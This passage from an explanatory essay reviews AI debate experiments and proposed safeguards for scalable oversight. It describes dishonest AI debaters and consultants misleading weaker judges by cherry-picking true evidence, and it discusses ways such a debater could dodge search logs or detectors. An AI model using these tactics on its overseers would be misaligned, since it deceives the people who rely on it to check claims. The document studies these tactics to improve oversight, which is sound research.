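Michael and colleagues went through every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each, and noted what had gone wrong. One verdict could have several causes, and these were among the most common:

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
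| Honest side didn't present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

In consultancy, the dishonest expert withheld the evidence. A few judges got it anyway through careful questioning, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder as the body of evidence grows and experts become more skilful. In debate, the decisive passage was still sometimes missing, this time because the honest debater hadn't used it.

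That happened in about 11 of the 154 debates, or 7%. The true rate is probably higher, since an honest debater may also have missed important evidence in debates that it won. In the earlier example, p is the probability that an opponent finds a decisive trial. Even with the whole text available, these debaters had a p of at most about 93%. An opponent searching the web will presumably do worse.

Michael and colleagues expect more skilled honest debaters to make fewer of these mistakes. But they point out that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too, so only further experiments can show which effect is larger.

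### From student debaters to language models

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right no more often after debate (78%) than after consultancy (80%). In debates, GPT-4 revealed only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing when it had to defend a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant, compared with 74% with an honest one.

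Those results come from a 2023 model. A year later, Khan and colleagues also had language models debate a story that the judges couldn't read, and found that debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, and accuracy rose when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. So when both debaters can read the whole story, extra skill seems to help the honest debater more than the one building a false case from real quotations.

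Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than in the hidden-story experiments. They suggest that part of the earlier advantage came from retrieving evidence, not from better checking of arguments.

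On this reading, the hidden-story results are more relevant to cherry-picking, because an honest opponent has to retrieve the passages the other side left out. They are also harder to extend to the open web, where retrieval is the step most likely to fail.

### What a critic adds when nothing is hidden

Elasky and colleagues tested what debate adds when the judge can see the whole problem. One model solves a programming task or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The researchers don't assign either side an answer to defend. The consultancy condition has no critic.

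The experiment used five pairs of debater and judge models. For three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, although one of these gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. For the other two, debate made no clear difference. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

Where debate helped, the improvement came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. For example, the critic could give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could check it. This is similar to exposing an omission, because the first model argued for its program without mentioning that input.

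In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less after receiving a critic's objection and treated it as one more opinion. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairs. If it also applies to omissions, an honest debater who says that 20 unfavourable studies are missing will gain little from a judge that notes the disagreement without checking the claim.

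Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the effect came from a single critique. This may not hold for cherry-picking. One failing input is enough to show that a program is incorrect, but a dishonest debater can respond to an unfavourable study by citing another favourable one.

### Covid claims with sources from the web

The experiment closest to an open-world debate is in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues. It used 121 claims about covid that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking viral aerosols.

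The researchers collected the top 15 Google results for each claim and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts. They assembled a pool of factual sources supporting the true version of the claim and misinformation supporting the false one. The factual sources were easy to find, but the researchers often had to search unreliable websites or low-ranked results for the misinformation. GPT-4o also played the debaters and the consultant, citing sources from this pool. The consultant's instructions included the words "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

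Judges read what the models wrote about the sources but had no access to the sources. Some of the AI judges had instructions to treat evidence as verified if it came with a highlighted phrase and a web address. An address shows where a claim supposedly comes from, but not whether the source supports it.

The human judges were 68 Americans. Half had mainstream views on covid, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges gave an answer, went through three rounds with the models, and answered again. The table shows how often they were right before and after, over 448 sessions of each kind.

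| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The average for consultancy combines very different results for honest and dishonest consultants. The published session counts imply that accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the true answer, and fell from about 61% to 37% when it defended the false one. With debate, accuracy was 70%. An opponent therefore protected judges from a dishonest consultant, but when the consultant was honest, adding an opponent lowered accuracy by about 14 points, compared with about four in the hidden-story debates between people.

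Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. The average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the truth was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than these judges did after consultancy.

### Judges who already had an opinion

Mainstream judges were hardly more accurate than sceptics before the sessions began. Evidently, someone can believe that vaccines and masks work without knowing which specific claims about antibodies or cloth masks are true.

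Mainstream judges started with the right answer and ended with the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics changed their minds in much the same way under both conditions, and debate's lead of 4.7 points among them could be chance. A direct test of whether debate's benefit depended on prior beliefs wasn't statistically significant either, so the results don't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more.

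The choice of judges is a bigger problem for the comparison. All 68 judges took part in the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, these judges had also had practice. Their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher than accuracy before the consultancies, so they don't seem to have known much more about covid. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, which would make debate look more effective than it is.

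Rahman and colleagues also ran the experiment with AI judges. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges. It was right 78.5% of the time when it played a person with a given background and beliefs and the debaters knew about that persona. Only AI judges assessed a further 184 claims about climate. On these claims too, a consultant who was wrong sharply reduced the judges' accuracy. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o's verdicts were affected by which side spoke first.

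Two AI models classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. The most common was citing conflicting evidence, which appeared in about 67% of debates and in 43% to 56% of consultancies. Opponents did bring in contrary evidence, as they should in theory. But the pool contained misinformation, so a dishonest debater could cite a false article. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how often a judge went wrong because of a true but selective case.

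### Debaters without documents

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no privileged access to information. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about details of ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person answered a question, took part in one session of debate or consultancy, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

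The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance.

The researchers kept the two sides apart by requiring each debater to argue in line with a general position on the topic. One debater defending a false claim about American policy had to argue consistently with the idea that supersonic aircraft never existed. That is hard to do with only true statements, so these debates probably tested how well people resist fabrication more than how well they resist the selective use of true evidence.

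AI judges gained little from debate. Among the judges that the researchers hadn't given any beliefs, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that chance almost certainly doesn't explain.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and that the stronger models had probably learned most of these facts in training. This fits the idea that much of debate's benefit comes from retrieving evidence. A debater gains little by omitting a fact the judge already knows, but Gemma's result suggests that a debate can still lead a weak judge to abandon a correct answer.

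The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when nothing was hidden and the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model as the debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion requires a capable judge.

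### The same facts, argued differently

Liu and colleagues ran debates about detective stories in which both sides had the whole story and had to keep to its facts. They then rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, more technical, fallacious, or anchored to information the judge had seen early on. Each of 369 human judges read one debate and chose between two suspects.

The changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Estimates for the four kinds of change ran from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The researchers used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so the figure applies to rhetoric they had already screened for effect.

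The experiment shows that choices of presentation like those in JANUS can change verdicts even when the opponent has all the facts. It doesn't measure how much selection misleads, because the openings, with each side's preselected facts, were identical in the original and rewritten debates, so any harm the selection did was present in both. Apart from an extra supporting reason in the longer arguments, the plan of what to argue and which facts to cite stayed largely the same.

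The judges' overall accuracy is more worrying. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than chance. The task was hard, because the innocent suspect was the one readers of the story had found most suspicious. Still, these debates met several of the conditions under which an opponent should help, since both sides had the evidence and neither was allowed to invent any.

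The 22-point gap could come from speaking order, which would be a warning sign by Kovařík and Carey's test, or from one pair of stories being harder to solve than the other pair. Each story kept the same order throughout, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The format also limited an opponent's ability to correct omissions because debaters could not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals. If the second speaker left a fact out of its main argument, the first speaker could not add it later.

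Recognising the rhetoric may have helped people resist it. Of the 88 people who correctly said which side the researchers had rewritten, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. But people were asked which side had been rewritten after they gave their verdict, so they may have looked more critically at the style of a side they had already rejected.

### The missing comparison

The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to combine their results:

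| Experiment | Evidence pool | Who could search it | Check on the evidence | What the judge saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | One story | Both debaters | Highlighting of exact quotations | Arguments and quotations | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | One story | Both debaters | Software that matched quotations | Arguments and quotations | 88% with debate |
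| Elasky and colleagues | A problem and a proposed solution | Debaters and judge | Judge could test claims against the problem | Everything | Debate better for three of five model pairs |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | Web sources, some of them misinformation | Researchers, who gave the models a pool | Citations with web addresses | Arguments, not sources | 70% with debate, 60% with consultancy |
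| Carro and colleagues, human judges | What the model already knew | No documents to search | No documents to check | Arguments | 58% with debate, 49% with consultancy |
| Liu and colleagues | One detective story | Both debaters | Instructions to use only the story's facts | Arguments | Rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 points |

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to isolate the effect of selecting evidence in a debate that uses open sources and only true statements. The MNIST experiment limited debaters to choosing real evidence, but that evidence was image pixels rather than statements.

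Two other projects each have part of what such an experiment would need. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), AI agents search for new evidence in each round of a fact-checking debate, so live searching is feasible. But a judge steps in only if the agents fail to agree, so they have less reason to hide evidence. The AI fact-checkers in *Cherry-pick Override* can call a cherry-picked claim "conflicting", but according to the subtitle they "under-use" verdicts that take neither side. They also don't watch a debate, and they receive the evidence ready-made, so nobody has to find the missing context.

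A direct test would use questions that researchers have settled but the judges can't answer, with plenty of real evidence on both sides. One debater would have to defend the false answer. It could search the web freely, while the experimenters recorded every search and every document it opened. A separate checker would remove any statement that the documents didn't support. Different groups of judges would then see different material:

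| What the judges see | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| A random sample of documents from a neutral search | How well judges do without any selection |
| The dishonest debater's chosen documents and arguments | The harm from one-sided selection and presentation |
| The same case, with replies from an opponent who has the full search record | How much an opponent can repair when it knows what the debater left out |
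| The same case, with replies from an opponent who searches alone | How much of that repair is lost when the opponent has to find the evidence |

The search records would show how often the opponent found the decisive item, which is the probability p in the earlier calculation. They would also show which documents the dishonest debater read and withheld, and which it never opened, like the billing records in the thermostat example.

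This would take more judges than most existing studies had. An experiment needs about 360 independent verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy. It would need only about 35 in each to detect a gap as large as the one Rahman and colleagues found between debate (70%) and a dishonest consultant (37%). A small study could therefore detect a severe effect but couldn't rule out a moderate one.

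Settled questions also make the honest side's job easier than it would be in practice. The study that settled a question is usually well known, so the honest side can find it with a simple search. Experimenters could block everything published after a certain date, leaving both sides to argue from the mixed evidence available before the answer was clear. But a model may have learned the answer in training and would then know what to look for.

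## Rules and checks that could expose omissions

Better rules might help an honest debater who can't find the missing evidence or has no room to show it. Most of the candidates come from courts, medicine and fact-checking, where people have dealt with selective evidence for much longer. Few have had a trial in AI debate:

| Rule or check | Where it comes from | Tests in AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the words around a quotation | US trials | None known |
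| Duty to reveal adverse evidence | Litigation | None known |
| Search plan fixed in advance, or random sampling | Systematic reviews and audits | None known |
| Search logs, or a judge who can search | Research practice | AI agents have searched during debates, but no test of logs is known |
| Questions from the judge | Courts | Tested, with no improvement |
| Questioning a copy of the opponent, or debating fairness | Debate research | Proposed, but no controlled test is known |
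| Automated detection | News and fact-checking | None known |
| Several judges | Juries | Tested with people and AI models |

### Showing the words around a quotation

Suppose a prosecutor reads out "The murder weapon was mine" from a defendant's confession but omits the next words, "but I had sold it months earlier." In US federal courts, the rule of completeness (Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence) lets the defence insist that the jury hear the omitted words straight away. The rule covers any other part of the statement, or any other statement, "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time."

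*Two Rules of Completeness* (Bouck, 2025) gives two reasons for Rule 106: words taken out of context can mislead a court, and the damage may be impossible to repair later. Under the older common law, the defence had to wait its turn, but Rule 106 lets it interrupt. An amendment dated 1 December 2023 (House Judiciary Committee, *Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2025) extended the rule to spoken statements.

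Debate software could do something similar automatically. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge saw all the quotations in the order they appear in the story, but not the text between them. If the software added 250 characters on either side of each 250-character quotation, a round could reveal 5.4% of an average story instead of 1.8%, but the judge would have three times as much to read and would still miss a reversal two pages later. The software would probably work better if it followed Rule 106 and let the opponent choose the missing lines, without counting them towards the opponent's quota.

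Bouck describes two standards for how far the right extends. The narrow one admits only what is needed to explain the quoted part, and the broad one admits whatever gives a fair impression. In one murder case, prosecutors showed parts of a videotaped confession in which the defendant seemed remorseless. An appeal court applied the narrow standard and upheld the exclusion of other parts in which he was crying. In the thermostat debate, the dishonest side took the Moss family's story from a newsletter that also printed letters from eleven tenants whose bills went up. The broad standard might admit those letters, but the narrow one probably wouldn't, because they don't explain anything about the Moss family.

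Even the broad standard doesn't cover most cherry-picking. The committee that drafted the 2023 amendment noted that a statement doesn't qualify just because it contradicts what the other side presented. A debater can quote five favourable studies in full and still leave out 20 unfavourable ones. A dishonest debater could also use the rule against an honest one by demanding that the judge read every minor qualification in the honest debater's sources.

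### Making each side reveal what hurts it

The debater that left out the 20 studies may be best placed to mention them. Courts impose some duties to disclose evidence. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Prosecutors must give the defence important evidence that favours the defendant.

Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour. They generally have to mention a binding legal authority that goes directly against them if the other side has missed it, but they don't have to volunteer unfavourable facts. The usual exception is a hearing with only one side present, where the lawyer must reveal all the important facts because nobody else will. By the same reasoning, an AI consultant, which has no opponent, should have a heavier duty to disclose than an AI debater.

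Bouck points to a related idea in Rule 502. A party that deliberately discloses some of its privileged material can lose the right to withhold the rest, if the documents concern the same subject and "ought in fairness to be considered together". Under a similar rule, a debater that cites one study from a database would have to let its opponent see everything else it retrieved there.

A simpler version would require each debater to list the strongest evidence it found against its own answer. Two models in JANUS followed instructions of this sort, but they had no reward for winning. A debater rewarded for winning could comply by admitting something harmless, such as "Some homes needed their night settings adjusted," which sounds candid. It could also hand over thousands of documents and leave its opponent to find the ones that matter.

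Other legal systems rely less on the parties. In France, an investigating judge handles the most serious criminal cases and has to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. German civil judges question witnesses themselves and usually choose the experts. A party gains little by hiding a document that the court finds anyway, so this safeguard depends heavily on how well the court searches.

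The equivalent in AI debate would be a third model that gathers evidence for the judge and has no stake in the verdict. If overseers could trust a model to do this fairly, they would hardly need a debate. A neutral model from the same developer would also tend to overlook the same sources as the debaters. Dewatripont and Tirole also showed that two opposed advocates can be better value than one neutral investigator.

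### Deciding what counts before anyone looks

Medical researchers who review a body of studies could easily choose the ones they like. To prevent this in a systematic review, they write down the question, the databases, the search terms and the criteria for including a study before they search. They then have to account for every study that meets the criteria. In the drug example, such a plan would settle in advance whether the manufacturer's 15 unpublished trials count, and whether success means an improvement in the first week or the twelfth.

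The plan has to come first, because it is easy to find a respectable rule that justifies a choice already made. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* with a rejected loan application. The lender has to explain what change would have led to approval, and there are five valid explanations. The one with the fewest changes is that the applicant should have had a slightly higher income and been male. To avoid revealing that gender matters, the lender can say that it prefers the smallest overall change, measured across all the features, which selects a small raise, a permanent job and one more year of age. Both rules are common, so an auditor who hears only about the second has little to object to.

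Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picked explanations can be hard to tell from other explanations, even when an auditor has full access to the procedure. The ordinary variation between valid explanations was often larger than any difference cherry-picking made. They recommend prioritizing standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

These procedures may not work for an AI debater, which may have learned much of the literature in training. A plan it writes before searching can still favour studies it was trained on. The debaters could instead agree on a plan before sides are assigned, so that neither could tailor the search terms or criteria to its own side.

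The judge could also draw sources at random. Three studies drawn from the pool of 30 would include at least one unfavourable result 97% of the time, which should make the judge doubt a case that shows only favourable ones. But if the debater left out a single decisive trial among the 30, three draws would find it only 10% of the time. Sampling therefore works best when the contrary evidence is spread across many studies, which is also when an opponent finds it hardest to convey.

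The judge needs a list of studies to draw from, so a dishonest debater will try to influence which studies are on it. If the debater gets the manufacturer's 15 favourable trials included, the chance that at least two of three sampled studies are favourable rises from 25% to 58%.

### Recording the search

If software records every search a debater makes and every document it opens, the opponent can see what the debater found and left out. A strategic judge can also use the log to learn how many studies the debater had to choose from. In the earlier calculation, the drug was 95% likely to work if the debater picked its five favourable studies from six, but only 50.3% likely if it picked them from 30.

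A debater can keep unfavourable evidence out of its log by not looking for it. The thermostat debater never opened the billing records, so the log would show only that it didn't search for them. A model that knows the literature from training could open only five favourable studies. It could also open thousands of irrelevant documents to hide the few that matter, although this would be more of a problem for a human judge than for an AI opponent.

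Hinns and colleagues warn that reproducing a reported result doesn't rule out selective disclosure, because the provider may have obtained other results and withheld them. Debate has an advantage here because the people running it control the debaters' computers, so they can record every search rather than rely on each side's account.

The judge could also have a search tool, which would help most with facts that are easy to look up, such as whether a journal has retracted a study. A judge from outside the field may not know which terms to search for when the information is harder to find.

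Finding true material can also make an AI judge's answer worse. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that each of six models could answer correctly without help, then added a passage that was true but didn't apply to the question. The models switched to the wrong answer that the passage suggested 29% of the time, and declined to answer another 12% of the time. False passages that seemed to apply misled them 75% of the time.

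The 29% overstates how vulnerable most of the models were. Five of them averaged 21%, while OLMo-2-13B reached 73%. It chose the wrong answer 62% of the time even with passages it had judged inapplicable in a separate check, so a judge like that would need to do more than recognise irrelevant evidence.

### Asking what the other side found

A debater can leave out unfavourable studies without saying anything false. In cross-examination, its opponent can ask whether it found any, and it then has to say yes, lie or evade the question. A log of the debater's searches would make a lie easy to prove.

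Barnes and colleagues proposed letting the honest debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy can't tell which missing study the questioner has in mind. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, calls this kind of questioning a robust deterrent to debaters who mislead the judge with a sweeping story that doesn't fit their earlier arguments.

Simpler questioning has been less promising. Khan and colleagues found no improvement over standard debate when a human judge could ask questions each round, so Kenton and colleagues left such questioning out of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In the experiments run by Michael and colleagues and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges could ask questions in both the debates and the consultancies, so these experiments can't show how much the questions helped. Without a log, the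 judges also couldn't check what a debater said about its own search.

In the land negotiations, a true but evasive answer misled nearly all the sellers, so questions about omissions should probably require a yes, a no or a number.

Adding a round whenever the judge changes their mind might also help. In 33% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. An extra round would give the honest debater a last chance to point out what was missing, though the dishonest debater would also get another turn.

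Kovařík and Carey name selective evidence as a possible failure of debate and suggest holding a separate debate about whether one side is arguing fairly. They warn that fairness may be harder to judge than the original question. In the thermostat case, the heating came on at night in 90 homes. Whether it was unfair to leave out that number depends on how much the night heating added to the bills, which is part of what the judge is trying to find out. In the separate debate, both sides can also cherry-pick examples of each other's unfairness.

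They mention two other possibilities. One is to test people before and after a debate to measure how much they learned. A judge who can't say roughly how many of the 400 homes saved money has probably learned too little. However, someone has to know the answer to mark the test. The other possibility is to let the judge disregard a debate that seems suspicious or uninformative, instead of always picking a winner.

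### Software that looks for omissions

Automated detectors mostly work by comparing a text with a more complete account. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a report that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census, which leaves out that the government will supply them. The paper's software labels such half-truths and rewrites them as accurate statements. The software learns from claims paired with written justifications, so in those cases somebody has already found the missing fact.

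*On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) compares articles about the same event. If other outlets report an important statement and one article doesn't, the software flags the omission. It can wrongly flag an article that words the statement differently, and it can miss coverage that it has grouped with another event. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) also compares an article with related coverage, and uses a language model to infer why the writer left something out. In a debate, these methods would need the rest of the evidence pool, which the honest debater may not have found either.

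Some omissions leave clues in the text. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) quotes a German newspaper's report that "only half" of people polled considered the public broadcaster ARD politically balanced, while 22% thought it leaned left. These figures leave out more than a quarter of the respondents. Other clues include missing context and a large imbalance in the space each view gets. But a debater can leave out the numbers, so that no one notices percentages falling short of 100%, and one-sidedness isn't much of a clue when the rules require each side to argue for one answer.

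*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) describes software that flags possible cherry-picking when items of evidence conflict. An example is evidence that mass testing helps to trace infections alongside evidence that it keeps healthy people from work. This test seems backwards for debate, because five favourable studies chosen from 30 would agree with each other and could pass, while an honest summary of all 30 would contain conflicts and might be flagged.

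This software scored 0.82 out of 1 on a combined measure of how well it extracts causes and effects from a text, and a language model correctly identified 33 of 40 relations between events in claims and evidence. Both figures are for parts of the software, and neither measures how often it catches cherry-picking.

*RCMN* (2026) tested whether models could explain how public messages mislead, given only the claim and some context. The models could often work out how readers would interpret a message and what its author intended, but they were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information. A detector may therefore be more useful for suggesting where a debater should search than for deciding whether its opponent cherry-picked. If training penalised debaters whenever a detector flagged them, they could learn to omit facts in ways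 the detector misses.

### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues tested whether panels judge debates better than individuals. They compared voting with discussion, using both people and AI models:

| Panel | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
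| People, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted votes | 52.5% | 55.3% | No discussion |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven varied AI judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The voting figures are for group decisions, while the discussion figures are for individual members. The copies of Claude Sonnet 4 started near 50% because the researchers had given about half of them a false general belief about the topic. The varied judges had the same mix of beliefs but started higher.

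Weighted voting among people had the best result, a statistically significant improvement of nearly 20 points, but most of that improvement came from the debate itself. Carro and colleagues obtained the voting results by reanalysing answers from people in their debate and discussion experiments. Those people were right 61.3% of the time individually after the debate, and combining their votes added about one point without weighting or four with it.

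None of the AI panels improved significantly from before the debate to the end. The varied panel lost three points during the debate, then gained six from discussion. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. The opposite was true in varied panels. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

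AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) puts the correlation between the errors of judges from the same Qwen3 model at 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are equivalent to only 1.04 independent ones. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries correctly judged whether answers were right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

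When evidence is cherry-picked, a panel can be wrong more often than a single judge, even if its members judge independently. Suppose the drug is useless and nobody has exposed the five favourable studies as a selection. Half the judges are naive and vote for the drug. The other half allow for selection, put the chance that the drug works at about 50%, and toss a coin. A single judge is then wrong 75% of the time, a majority of three 84% of the time, and a majority of seven 93% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence makes this worse, because the naive judges are 97% sure that the drug works.

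Panels of judges can reduce mistakes that differ from one member to another, but all members see the same incomplete transcript. Panels might catch more omissions if each member searched for evidence separately and could show the others what they found.

### The thermostat dispute under three rules

Suppose the thermostat debate has a search plan that the debaters agree on before they get their sides, a log of every search, and direct questions that require a yes, a no or a number.

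The two debaters start by listing the records that would show whether the thermostats cut heating costs. Neither knows which answer it will defend, so both have a reason to choose sensible records. They would presumably list the energy supplier's bills for the 400 homes before and after installation, along with bills for similar homes that didn't get the thermostats. They also agree that "cut costs" means lowering the average bill.

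The dishonest debater still opens with the Moss family and the other true sentences. But according to its log, it read the newsletter and the manufacturer's website and ignored the bills on the agreed list. The honest debater reads the bills and reports that they rose in 280 of the 400 homes. If the other side disputes this, the judge can check 20 homes at random, with about a 95% chance of finding that bills rose in most of them.

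The dishonest debater might then blame a cold winter. That's a fair point, but the plan already covers it because the average bill in similar homes stayed the same. When the honest debater asks how many homes "needed their night settings adjusted", the dishonest one has to answer 90 or claim not to know. If the dishonest debater opened a document containing the figure, the log will contradict that claim.

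Suppose the supplier refuses to release the bills. The honest debater can still ask how many homes the "120 households" came from, and the answer is 400. That number weakens the claim, but the judge still can't tell whether the other 280 paid more or just never told the newsletter. The debater can also show the letters from the eleven tenants, but the judge can't work out the average bill from them. The judge can see from the agreed list that the best evidence is missing and, if the rules allow, should withhold a verdict until someone obtains the bills.
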